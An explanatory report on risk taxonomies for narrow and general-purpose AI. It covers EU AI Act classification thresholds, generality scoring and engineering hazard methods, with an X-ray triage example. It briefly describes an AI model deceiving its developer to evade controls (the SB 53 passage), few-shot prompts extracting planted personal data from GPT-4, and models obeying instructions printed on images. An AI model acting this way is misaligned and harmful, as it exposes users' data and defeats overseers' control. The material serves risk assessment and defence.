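# Risk taxonomies for general-purpose AI and for narrow AI systems

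## What a risk taxonomy is and what it is for

A risk taxonomy sorts the harms a technology can cause, or the things that lead to them, into defined categories. It applies to many products rather than one. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) puts the number of AI risk taxonomies at 74 or more, and the MIT AI Risk Repository, which pools entries from many of them, lists over 1,700 risks.

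The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines narrow AI as software for one specific task or a few very similar ones. Programs that read X-rays or score loan applications are examples. The report contrasts narrow AI with general-purpose AI, which can perform a variety of tasks. Chatbots that write, translate, program and answer medical questions are a familiar example. The difference matters because the task is the natural place to start when drawing up a taxonomy. If a program only reads X-rays, its maker can work through the ways it could misread one.

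### Hazard, event, consequence, risk

Two international documents supply most of the vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, covers harm to people, property and the environment. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reproduces the international vocabulary standard ISO 31073, covers risk to any of an organisation's objectives, including financial ones.

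Hot oil in a pan on the stove is a *hazard*, a potential source of harm. A *risk source* is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with something else. The oil is a risk source, but so are a pan handle that sticks out over the edge of the stove and the cook's habit of taking phone calls in the next room, though neither can burn anyone by itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) makes the same distinction for AI. Hazards are the risk sources with an inherently harmful property or state, while poor data or unclear authority over decisions can generate risk without being harmful in themselves.

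An *event* is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, such as a child reaching up and pulling the handle. (An event can also be something expected that fails to happen, such as a smoke alarm not sounding.) The *consequence* is the outcome of the event, here a burn to the child's arm. The *risk* is the possible burn, described by how probable it is and how severe it would be.

That definition of risk comes from the safety guide. The vocabulary standard has a much broader one, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers good surprises as well as bad. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety guide for the most capable AI systems because their concern is protecting people. The European Union's AI Act also defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The other terms are less settled. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a hazard as an event or activity that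 could cause harm, which would make the child's tug the hazard and leave no term for the oil. Checking early how two taxonomies use these terms keeps the same accident from being listed twice when they are merged.

Engineers can put usable numbers on probability and severity when they know the setting well. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Ziosi and colleagues cite that figure as the kind of risk threshold that developers of the most capable AI systems lack. Those developers mostly set thresholds on what a model can do, as a stand-in for risk.

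A risk has to be identified before anyone can estimate it. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) therefore separates risk identification, the search for hazards and other sources of harm, from risk analysis, which estimates likelihood and severity. Taxonomies are used mainly for identification.

### Why the same software can be low-risk in one place and high-risk in another

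Oil in a pan can be just as hot in a restaurant as in a home, but in the restaurant the people near it are trained adults with aprons, and no child can reach the stove. ISO/IEC note that an employer can often control risks through training and protective equipment in ways that a household cannot. In their scheme, the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage.

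Researchers who study natural disasters divide risk slightly differently, and *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) applies their division to AI. On this account, risk arises from a hazard, *exposure* (the people or things the hazard could harm) and *vulnerability* (how susceptible those people or things are). If any of the three is missing, there is no risk. For example, an eruption on an island with no people or property is a hazard without exposure, so it poses no risk.

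Their AI examples differ in which component contributes most to the risk. For a program that detects skin cancer, it is the hazard, since a missed cancer can kill. For a recommender system, which picks the videos or advertisements a person sees, it is exposure. Any one bad suggestion does little damage, but the system reaches practically everyone on a large platform. For a social robot, it is the vulnerability of the users, who are old and frail in a care home or young in a school. The robot's errors are mostly breaches of manners, and it has few users.

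The split also explains why one program can deserve two risk ratings. Suppose a hospital uses the skin-cancer detector as a second opinion, and a dermatologist still examines every patient. Now suppose a company puts the same detector into a free phone app, and people who have no doctor treat a result of "benign" as final. The error rate may be the same, but exposure has grown from one hospital's patients to anyone with a phone, and vulnerability has risen because no dermatologist checks the result. So a taxonomy can name the hazard but cannot assign it a fixed level of risk, because the level depends on where people use the software.

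Risk can be reduced by acting on the hazard, the exposure or the vulnerability. Governments removed a hazard when they banned asbestos, an engineer who closes a cracked bridge reduces exposure, and a spam filter makes its users less vulnerable. Zanotti and colleagues concede that, for general-purpose software, nobody can reduce a hazard that nobody has specified. Exposure can still be controlled, for instance by limiting the number of early users, but they caution that some risks may emerge only at the scale of a whole society, and a small trial would miss them.

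### Models, systems and how developers make them

So far, "software" has meant both models and systems, which a taxonomy needs to keep apart. A *model* is the trained network that turns an input into an output, and a *system* is the product built around it. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access, content processing and links to other applications. Some of the parts added to a model make the product safer, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests, while others let the model plan, pursue goals and act on the world.

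The same model can be used in a homework helper and in an accounting tool that is allowed to make payments. A taxonomy that covers only models would leave out what can go wrong with the payments, while one that covers only products would have to list every fault of the model again for each product.

Developers usually train a narrow system on labelled examples. For instance, radiologists mark each of many thousand chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and a training program adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections inside the network, until the model's answers match the labels. A general-purpose language model instead starts with self-supervised training, in which the correct answers come from the data itself. The program hides the next word of a text, the model guesses it, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. This requires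 no labelling, so the developer can use text from across the internet. Bengio and colleagues describe training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned grammar, chemistry and programming, since all of these help with guessing the next word. The developer then adapts it by training it further on selected examples and by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones.

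The important difference for the taxonomy is that the narrow model's developer has a complete list of the answers the model can give, which are the labels on the X-rays. The developer of the general-purpose model has no such list and finds out what the model can do largely by trying it.

### A taxonomy is not a risk register

People often use "taxonomy" loosely for any list of risks, and the ISO vocabulary that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted doesn't define the term. A taxonomy is most easily confused with a *risk register*, which Bengio and colleagues define as a repository of risks, their priorities, their owners and the plans for mitigating them. A register belongs to one organisation and usually covers one product. For example, a taxonomy might include "burns from hot liquids", while a restaurant's register would record that the deep fryer beside the back door has no splash guard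 and that the head chef is to fit one by Friday.

During risk identification, an assessor goes through the taxonomy, checks whether each category applies to the product, and enters those that do in the register. Ziosi and colleagues propose that the register also record its scope and assumptions, how the assessors found the risks, and what changed between versions. This is sensible because a reader can then tell whether a missing risk was ruled out or never considered.

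### What people use a taxonomy for, and what a missing category costs

The simplest use of a risk taxonomy is to remind people who are listing hazards of ones outside their own experience. Engineers have structured techniques for listing hazards, many of them a form of guided brainstorming. In a 2023 review cited by Ziosi and colleagues, Koessler and Schuett recommend taxonomies for AI, arguing that they reduce blind spots and give different parties a shared picture of the risks. They also warn that a taxonomy can give a false sense of completeness when little data supports it.

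A taxonomy can also organise testing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the auditing company Eticas, complain that almost all existing taxonomies stop at naming risks. They work through one entry in their own taxonomy, the leakage of personal information, to produce a grade. The entry's mechanisms include disclosure, in which someone types personal data into a conversation and the model later reveals it to another party, and memorization, in which the model reproduces personal data from its training material. For disclosure, they used published benchmark results on GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, in which testers planted email addresses and then tried to extract them. The model revealed none when asked without examples. After the testers showed it one example of a model disclosing an address, it disclosed 51% of the time, and after three examples 84%. These results score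 1, 4 and 5 on the company's 0-to-5 severity scale. The worst score sets the grade, which is an E, the lowest.

Averaging the three rates would have given 45% and hidden the useful finding that the model's refusals held only against users who made no effort to get around them. Separating the mechanisms also matters, because a taxonomy with a single entry for "privacy" would have applied one threshold to both memorization and disclosure. Eticas assigns the top severity to memorization at a 30% extraction rate but to disclosure only at 60%, because a user who typed in the data has at least some awareness of the exposure. The example is convincing evidence that categories shape tests, though the model is old, the thresholds are a first attempt, and outsiders can check the method only on this risk because the company has not published the calibration of its other entries.

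The same entry includes a third mechanism, in which one customer's data appears in another customer's session. Eticas has no test for it yet, but because the taxonomy lists it, the audit shows what the paper calls "a visible empty slot rather than a silent omission". Without that listing, the audit would have looked complete.

In law, a missing category can mean that nobody has to report an event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions in two statutes. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, includes a category for a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception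 materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. If a developer caught such deception before it did any damage, California would require a report within 15 days. The EU definition would not cover the case, because none of the listed harms would have occurred.

Ziosi and colleagues also note that companies may try to game legal definitions to reduce their obligations, and that a system wrongly classified as low-risk or as belonging to a single sector will get the wrong kind of scrutiny. General-purpose systems are especially easy to misclassify because they don't fit a single category.

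People who collect reports of AI failures also need categories. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) says that many general AI taxonomies grew out of the need to annotate such incidents. These taxonomies become outdated as the technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues describe a taxonomy that sorts incidents by technical method and predates the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It would now put most incidents under "other". They offer this as an illustration and have not counted the incidents, but the problem is real, because analysts learn nothing from a growing "other" category, and adding new categories breaks the comparison with earlier years.

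All these problems stem from how safety engineers use the word "safe". ISO/IEC defines it as protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. A product can therefore pass a careful assessment and still have a hazard that is on nobody's list. Under the ISO vocabulary, the risk left after treatment can include risk that nobody has identified.

### Extend the old taxonomy or build a new one

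Under the ISO/IEC steps for reducing risk, the assessor first identifies the likely users, then the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and only then the hazards that arise during that use. For an AI system that reads X-rays, the intended use and foreseeable misuse can be described in a page. The intended use of a general-purpose system is close to "whatever customers find it good for", which gives the assessor very little basis for identifying hazards. Zanotti and colleagues call large language models "multi-hazard systems" for this reason. The same model can misdiagnose a patient, lose an investor's money or help someone write malware, even if its designers anticipated none of these uses. Yet Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI-specific risk standards come from work on narrow systems.

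One response is to keep the existing taxonomies and add to them, since a misdiagnosis or an unfair loan decision does the same harm whichever kind of software made it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues keep familiar categories such as bias and privacy and add one for agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions with little human direction. They say the major regulations predate such systems. One objection is that adding entries only works if somebody knows which entries to add. Assessors of narrow systems knew because they could work through the system's task, but general-purpose software has no single task to work through.

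A taxonomy made for narrow systems might be extended to general-purpose ones, or they might need one built differently from the start. This depends partly on which systems count as general-purpose, which is less obvious than it seemed in the earlier examples. A hospital's X-ray reader, for instance, may well be a general-purpose model that someone has trained further on radiological images.

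## Deciding whether a system is narrow or general

In many cases, an assessor can decide whether an AI product, such as the X-ray reader, is narrow or general by using a legal definition and one multiplication. In harder cases, the assessor needs to measure what the model can do.

### The EU definition and the Commission's shortcut

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU AI Act classifies products by risk and general-purpose models by capabilities. The legal test for whether something is narrow or general therefore applies first to models. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data but doesn't require it. It excludes models used only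 for research or prototyping before a market release.

The 2026 amendments did not change this wording. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed only one of the Act's existing definitions, "safety component", and added two terms for company sizes. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no edits to Article 3(63).

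"Significant" and "wide" leave a lot to judgement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative criterion, under which a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission used this criterion instead of a list of required tasks because it decided that the models' uses are too varied for anyone to write a precise list.

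The Commission chose training compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can easily estimate. A recital of the Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters (the network's weights) and a lot of training data should count as general, and training such a model takes roughly 10^23 operations. The figure depends on the choice of reference models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the draft had 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its reference models were unrepresentative academic projects. The criterion also includes language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

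The guidelines recognise that the criterion can misclassify models in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech meets both parts of the criterion, since its output is text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does competently. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about models that only sharpen images, fill in damaged parts of pictures, read text aloud, or generate music or sound effects. Chess programs and weather models trained with that much compute don't meet the criterion, because they produce no language, images or video of the required kind. Conversely, a model below the compute threshold is general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. The compute figure is therefore a screening test, and classification still depends on the wording of Article 3(63).

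The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. An assessor should also check for a newer edition, because the text containing these figures is dated 18 July 2025, while the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026.

### Working the estimate

For many large language models, the guidelines approximate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

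where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. The 6 comes from the training procedure. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce the model's guess, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

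6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22

That is three quarters of the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. If the true figure were 30% higher, it would be about 9.8 × 10^22, still just below the threshold. The model is therefore not general-purpose under the indicative criterion.

The model is probably general all the same. The Commission doesn't name it, but the figures match those Microsoft published in 2024 for Phi-3-mini, a chat model that can run on a phone, answers questions on many subjects and writes code. It also has nearly four times the one billion parameters mentioned in the recital. Training the same network on 4.4 trillion tokens instead of 3.3 trillion would have put it over the threshold, though nobody would expect a third more text to turn a narrow model into a general one. Another of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters,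 less than a sixth as many, but exceeds the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. The calculation determines only the result of the Commission's screening test, not whether the model is general, and a taxonomy builder who relied on it alone would treat a chatbot as a single-task product.

Above a much higher threshold, 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and so carries *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to such models. A company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which works out to at least 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

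The 2026 amendments also left this figure unchanged, although the Act obliges the Commission to update it when the state of the art requires. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to a change. Even if updated, the figure would only separate some general-purpose models from others. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP can have as many different uses as one trained with 10^26, so its risk taxonomy has to be as broad.

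### Measuring generality directly

If compute is only a proxy, an assessor might prefer to test the model. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do so. Outside experts wrote it as advice for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

The assessor first defines the system under test, including any tools, since a model can do more with a calculator or web search than without. The assessor then checks whether the model can take instructions for new tasks, whether as text, speech or a few examples. If it cannot, it is not general-purpose, and the assessment can stop there.

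The remaining models take tests in four cognitive domains, which the researchers selected from a list of fourteen:

- attention and search, which means finding the relevant items in a mass of information
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as generalising from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The questions come from ADeLe, a collection of more than 16,000 questions drawn from existing benchmarks. A language model follows a written rubric to assign each question a difficulty level in every domain. Finding the one duplicate among 300 bank transactions, for example, would rate high on attention and close to zero on arithmetic.

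To score a model on reasoning, the assessor takes the questions at each reasoning level and discards any that are harder in some other respect. Otherwise a model that lost its place in a bank statement would seem bad at arithmetic. The score is the level at which the model gets half of the remaining questions right. Burden and colleagues would also like to anchor the levels to human performance, so that one person in a thousand could solve a level-3 question. Confirming a one-in-100,000 level directly would take about 100,000 test-takers, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions.

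The last step combines the domain scores into one figure for generality. The study prescribes no single formula. It compares three averages, which for domain scores a, b, c and d are:

- arithmetic mean: (a + b + c + d) / 4
- geometric mean: the fourth root of a × b × c × d
- harmonic mean: 4 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means differ in how much they penalise a weak score. Scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 have an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5. An assessor could instead require a pass in, say, three of the four domains. The choice of average made little difference for the fifteen language models in the study because their abilities were fairly even, and the researchers consider the arithmetic mean reasonable.

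The choice of threshold made far more difference. Eight of the fifteen models have an arithmetic mean above 3.5, four are above 4.0, and only one is above 4.5. These five show the problem:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Above 3.5 | Above 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 | no | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.70 | yes | no |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 | yes | no |
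| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.09 | yes | yes |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 | yes | yes |

Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers but write that 4.0 fits what users and experts would intuitively call general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example, but by their own figures it would narrowly fail. Llama 3.1 405B would also fail, which would be legally absurd because its training compute puts it in the class that the Act presumes to carry systemic risk, and only general-purpose models can be in that class. Yet a 14-billion-parameter model passes. DeepSeek made it by training a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, and the Commission's rules leave the larger model's training out of the compute estimate.

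Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would fix those two cases but would still exclude GPT-3.5-Turbo, which people used for essays, translations and computer code. Its arithmetic and harmonic means are almost identical, so it has no large gap in any domain. It misses the threshold because it is mediocre at everything. The combined figure therefore mixes breadth with skill. That may suit a regulator who wants to reduce paperwork for the makers of weak models, but it is wrong for a taxonomy, because people will still use a mediocre general model for many tasks and it will make more mistakes than a better one.

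The quick exclusion near the start is probably the most useful part of the procedure for someone building a taxonomy. If users can give the system a new task by describing it, its maker cannot list the tasks in advance. Checking for this takes minutes and doesn't require a question bank.

### General-purpose is a lower bar than general intelligence

Attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) use similar tests for a different purpose. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Like the Joint Research Centre study, the paper starts from the widely used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities. It tests ten of these, weighted equally, including general knowledge, mathematics, vision, hearing, speed and several kinds of memory.

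On this scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored a little under 60%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Burden and colleagues' four domains leave out memory, vision and hearing, so a chatbot that forgets each conversation can score well on them but poorly on this scale. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a single total can mislead, because a system could reach 90% and still be seriously impaired if the missing 10% were memory.

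A low AGI score is not evidence that a system is narrow. Companies were already using GPT-4 in tutoring, law and customer service when it was about a quarter of the way to the AGI standard. A taxonomy for general-purpose software has to apply long before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived.

### Generality as one scale among several

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) places AI systems on a grid that separates breadth from skill. It rates DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow but at the highest level of performance, and the early ChatGPT as general but only one level above "No AI".

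The physicist Anthony Aguirre adds autonomy. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how far a system can pursue a goal without a person directing each step, generality is the breadth of what it can do, and intelligence is how well it does it. Each is a matter of degree, and a system can be high on one and low on the others. (Aguirre goes on to argue that the combination of all three is what makes AI dangerous, but the classification is useful whether or not that is true.)

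The case for using all three is that a yes-or-no label for generality leaves out information an assessor needs. A chess program and a driverless car are both narrow, but the car acts in traffic without a person approving each action. A chatbot that drafts emails and an agent that also sends them may run on the same model and be equally general, but only the agent can send a client the wrong attachment without its user checking first.

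The scales have no agreed units. They also overlap, since a system has to reach some minimum skill at a task before the task counts towards its breadth. Autonomy depends heavily on the product's tools and permissions, so an assessor has to grade the product and not just the model. These problems would matter a great deal in a law that imposed fines, but for a taxonomy, a rough "high" or "low" on each scale is usually enough to show which parts of the list need the most work.

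### Borderline cases

The X-ray reader is a general model fine-tuned for one task. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning rarely comes close to that threshold. Training the 3.8-billion-parameter model further on 50 million tokens of radiology material would take about 1.1 × 10^18 operations, less than one sixty-thousandth of its original training compute.

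Under the EU AI Act, who must document a general-purpose model is a separate question from whether a product built on it is general. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI *system* as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes, so a narrow product can contain a general model. If an X-ray reader accepts only an image and returns one of twelve findings, the assessor can treat it as narrow because radiologists can't use it for other tasks. If it also has a text box for follow-up questions, it should count as general unless tests show that it refuses or fails at all other tasks. The assessor can't rely on how the product is marketed, because fine-tuning makes a model better at the chosen task without reliably removing its other abilities. Even the version without a text box needs a check, since some models that read both images and text will follow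 instructions printed on the image.

*A protein-structure model.* AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It is narrow because it cannot take instructions for other tasks and resembles the models of physical systems that the Commission excludes. The Commission singled out language because it lets a model discuss, explain and plan. Some related models write new protein sequences as strings of letters, which may look like text but don't give a model these abilities.

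Researchers can apply a predicted structure to drug design, crop science or the study of a virus, and some of those uses could be harmful. The assessor can work through the ways the prediction could be wrong, as with any narrow system, but must look well beyond the software to find ways people could misuse a correct prediction.

Whether a driverless car performs one task or hundreds depends on how finely one divides driving. Braking for a child, merging onto a motorway and reading a temporary road sign could each count as a task. Burden and colleagues note that the choice of what to call a task is tied to the choice of how many make a "wide range", so counting alone cannot settle whether the car is narrow or general. It is more helpful to ask what the passenger can request. The passenger can request a journey, so the car is a narrow system with high autonomy and a very varied environment.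 Its many hazards will all follow from driving. If the manufacturer adds a voice assistant that answers any question, the assistant is a general-purpose system inside a narrow one and needs its own assessment.

A phone assistant with separate programs for transcription, translation, navigation and photo editing serves many purposes, but it is not a general-purpose system under Article 3(66) of the EU AI Act, because none of its parts is a general-purpose model. A risk taxonomy should also treat it as narrow, as long as it only passes each request to the matching program. Its maker knows every service it offers and can assess each one, then assess how they interact. For example, a transcription error could make the navigation program give directions to the wrong town.

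An assessor should treat a product as general-purpose if it can combine its services to do tasks that no service was built for, even if every service is narrow and no part meets the legal definition. This is because its maker can no longer identify all its tasks from the list of services. For example, a planning component might take the request "get my mother to her appointment and explain the results to her in Polish" and work out which programs to call and in what order. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that collections of specialised services could together provide very general abilities.

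## Listing the hazards of a narrow system

Aircraft makers, chemical companies and medical-device firms list hazards in much the same way, and the method suits narrow software well. The assessor writes down what the system is for, who will use it and in what conditions, then breaks the system into parts and asks how each can fail. For each failure, the assessor traces its effects to the people it could hurt, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares that risk with a limit. If the risk is over the limit, the maker changes the design and the assessor repeats the analysis.

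The first step, describing the system's intended use, already reveals some hazards. A form from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, describes the intended use of BriefCase-Triage, a program that alerts doctors to urgent scans. The program is intended for one type of CT scan, which images the arteries of the lungs, and for patients aged 18 and over. Two hazards are therefore that someone could run it on a child's scan or on a different type of scan. According to the *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, the EU AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to consider the users' knowledge and training and the intended operating environment.

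### HAZOP, FMEA and fishbone analysis

Engineers in the chemical industry developed HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study. A team goes through the design section by section, states what should happen in each, and applies a fixed set of guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "late" and "other than". For a pipe that should carry 100 litres of cooling water a minute to a reactor, "less" prompts the team to ask what could reduce the flow, perhaps a clogged filter, and how hot the reactor would get. With "reverse", they ask whether the reactor's contents could flow back into the water supply, which few people would think of unprompted. The guidewords also work on software. For a program that sends alerts to doctors, "late" leads the team to consider an alert that arrives after the doctor's shift has ended, and "other than" one that goes to the wrong doctor.

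In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts by listing the ways each part of a system can fail, then works out what each failure would do to the whole system. An aircraft's fuel gauge, for example, can go blank or freeze at its last reading. The frozen gauge is more dangerous because the crew has no reason to doubt it.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, acknowledges that nobody can list the failure modes of every component in a modern microchip. Analysts instead list the ways the chip's function can fail, and can make up for the lost detail by assuming that every failure leads to the bad outcome. Neural networks need the same approach because no one can list the failure modes of millions of individual weights.

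Fishbone analysis works backward from the harm to its causes. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, illustrate it with the failure of an aircraft tyre. The team writes the failure at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton and draws a bone for each category of cause, such as equipment, people, environment and management. It then keeps asking "why?" along each bone. Under equipment, the team might find that the tyres do not match because someone replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

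The method is quick, but it handles feedback loops badly. A team that leaves out a category will also usually miss the causes in it. A risk taxonomy can supply the categories.

### Where the limits come from

In aviation, the assessor first decides how severe a failure would be, and the severity determines how probable it may be. The FAA uses these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect on people on board | Highest acceptable probability per flight-hour |
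|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would expect a given one-in-a-billion failure about once in 330 years.

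The figure of one in a billion goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and estimated that 10% of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That gave all system failures together a budget of one in 10 million. Checking the total for every aircraft would have been impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

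(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

If an aircraft had 1,000 possible catastrophic failures, each with a probability exactly at the limit, together they would add up to the entire accident rate of one in a million. The limit therefore works only if somebody can put an upper bound on the number of ways the aircraft can fail, which nobody can do for general-purpose software.

The FAA does not accept the calculation by itself. With narrow exceptions, it does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. It also does not accept a calculated probability below one in a billion if experience shows that the failure happens. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed under this combination of rules have had an acceptable service record.

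Some industries use two limits instead of one. Ziosi and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Operators have to reduce risks between these limits as far as is reasonably practicable.

### A worked example: flagging urgent chest X-rays

Suppose a hospital buys software that examines each new chest X-ray and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologists' queue. It is intended for adult patients and the hospital's two existing X-ray machines. Radiologists still read every image. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) describes this type of product similarly. The software alerts clinicians but removes nobody from the queue, and ordinary care continues.

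A short FMEA might look like this:

| Part | How it can fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Link from the X-ray machine | The image arrives late or not at all | An urgent scan waits in the ordinary queue |
| Model | It misses disease | An urgent scan waits in the ordinary queue |
| Model | It flags a healthy patient | Other patients wait longer |
| Alert | It goes to a doctor who is off duty | Nobody acts on the flag |
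| Radiologist | Treats an unflagged scan as normal | The patient goes home undiagnosed |

The FDA lists five hazards for this class of software: missed priority cases, delays for other patients, use on the wrong patients or equipment, device failure, and use of the flags as a diagnosis. The list can be this short because every product in the class does the same job.

The next step is to estimate how often the model fails. The figures here are illustrative. Of 10,000 patients scanned, 100 (1%) have the disease and 9,900 do not. The model flags 95% of the patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the healthy patients unflagged (its specificity).

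- Missed patients: 100 × 5% = 5
- False alarms: 9,900 × 10% = 990

The model flags 1,085 scans, and only 95 of them, about one in eleven, show the disease. When a disease is rare, even a small error rate among healthy patients produces more false flags than true ones. A "95% accurate" test can therefore be wrong about most of the patients it flags, which people often don't expect.

The harm done by the five misses depends on the disease. Suppose 100 scans are waiting each morning and a radiologist spends three minutes on each. The software moves about 11 of them forward, so a missed patient waits at most about 33 minutes longer than without it. That delay hardly matters for a slow-growing tumour, but it could kill someone with a collapsed lung. The assessor therefore has to rate severity separately for each disease, even though the software makes the same error in both cases.

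The maker can trade one error for the other by changing how suspicious an image must look before the software flags it. Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 98% but cuts specificity to 80%. The model now misses 2 patients instead of 5 and raises 1,980 false alarms instead of 990, which is 330 more false alarms for each extra patient found. It also marks a fifth of all scans as urgent, which makes the queue much less useful.

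Triage has no standard figure, like aviation's one in a billion, for choosing the right threshold. The FDA order requires the maker to specify its tests in advance and show that the triage works, for instance with evidence that clinicians review urgent images sooner, but it sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. In practice, the limit is set by comparison with ordinary care.

That comparison can turn out badly even when the software does what its maker promised. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led a randomised trial of AI triage, reports results from 93,326 chest X-rays at five English trusts. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. But patients still had to wait for CT scans and clinic appointments, so the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the software and 46 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Woznitza,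 Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, advise against using AI to reorder the queue for X-rays requested by family doctors. An assessor who looked only at reporting times would have overestimated the benefit of a correct flag, and probably the harm of a missed one too.

### Hazards outside the error rates

All the figures for the X-ray software depend on next year's scans resembling the test scans. If the hospital buys an X-ray machine that produces images with different contrast, the old error rates may no longer apply. Staff would probably notice a jump in false alarms, but they would be much less likely to notice a fall in sensitivity, because a missed case looks like every other unflagged scan until someone compares the radiologists' findings with the flags.

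Software can also work badly for one group of patients even when its average performance is good. Suppose 10 of the 100 diseased patients belong to a group that was rare in the training data, and 3 of the 5 misses are in that group. Sensitivity is then 70% for that group and about 98% for everyone else, while the overall figure is still 95%. Ten patients are also far too few to measure the group's sensitivity well, since finding 7 of 10 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 93%. The FDA therefore requires enough test cases to estimate performance and its uncertainty separately for each important subgroup, including groups defined by equipment.

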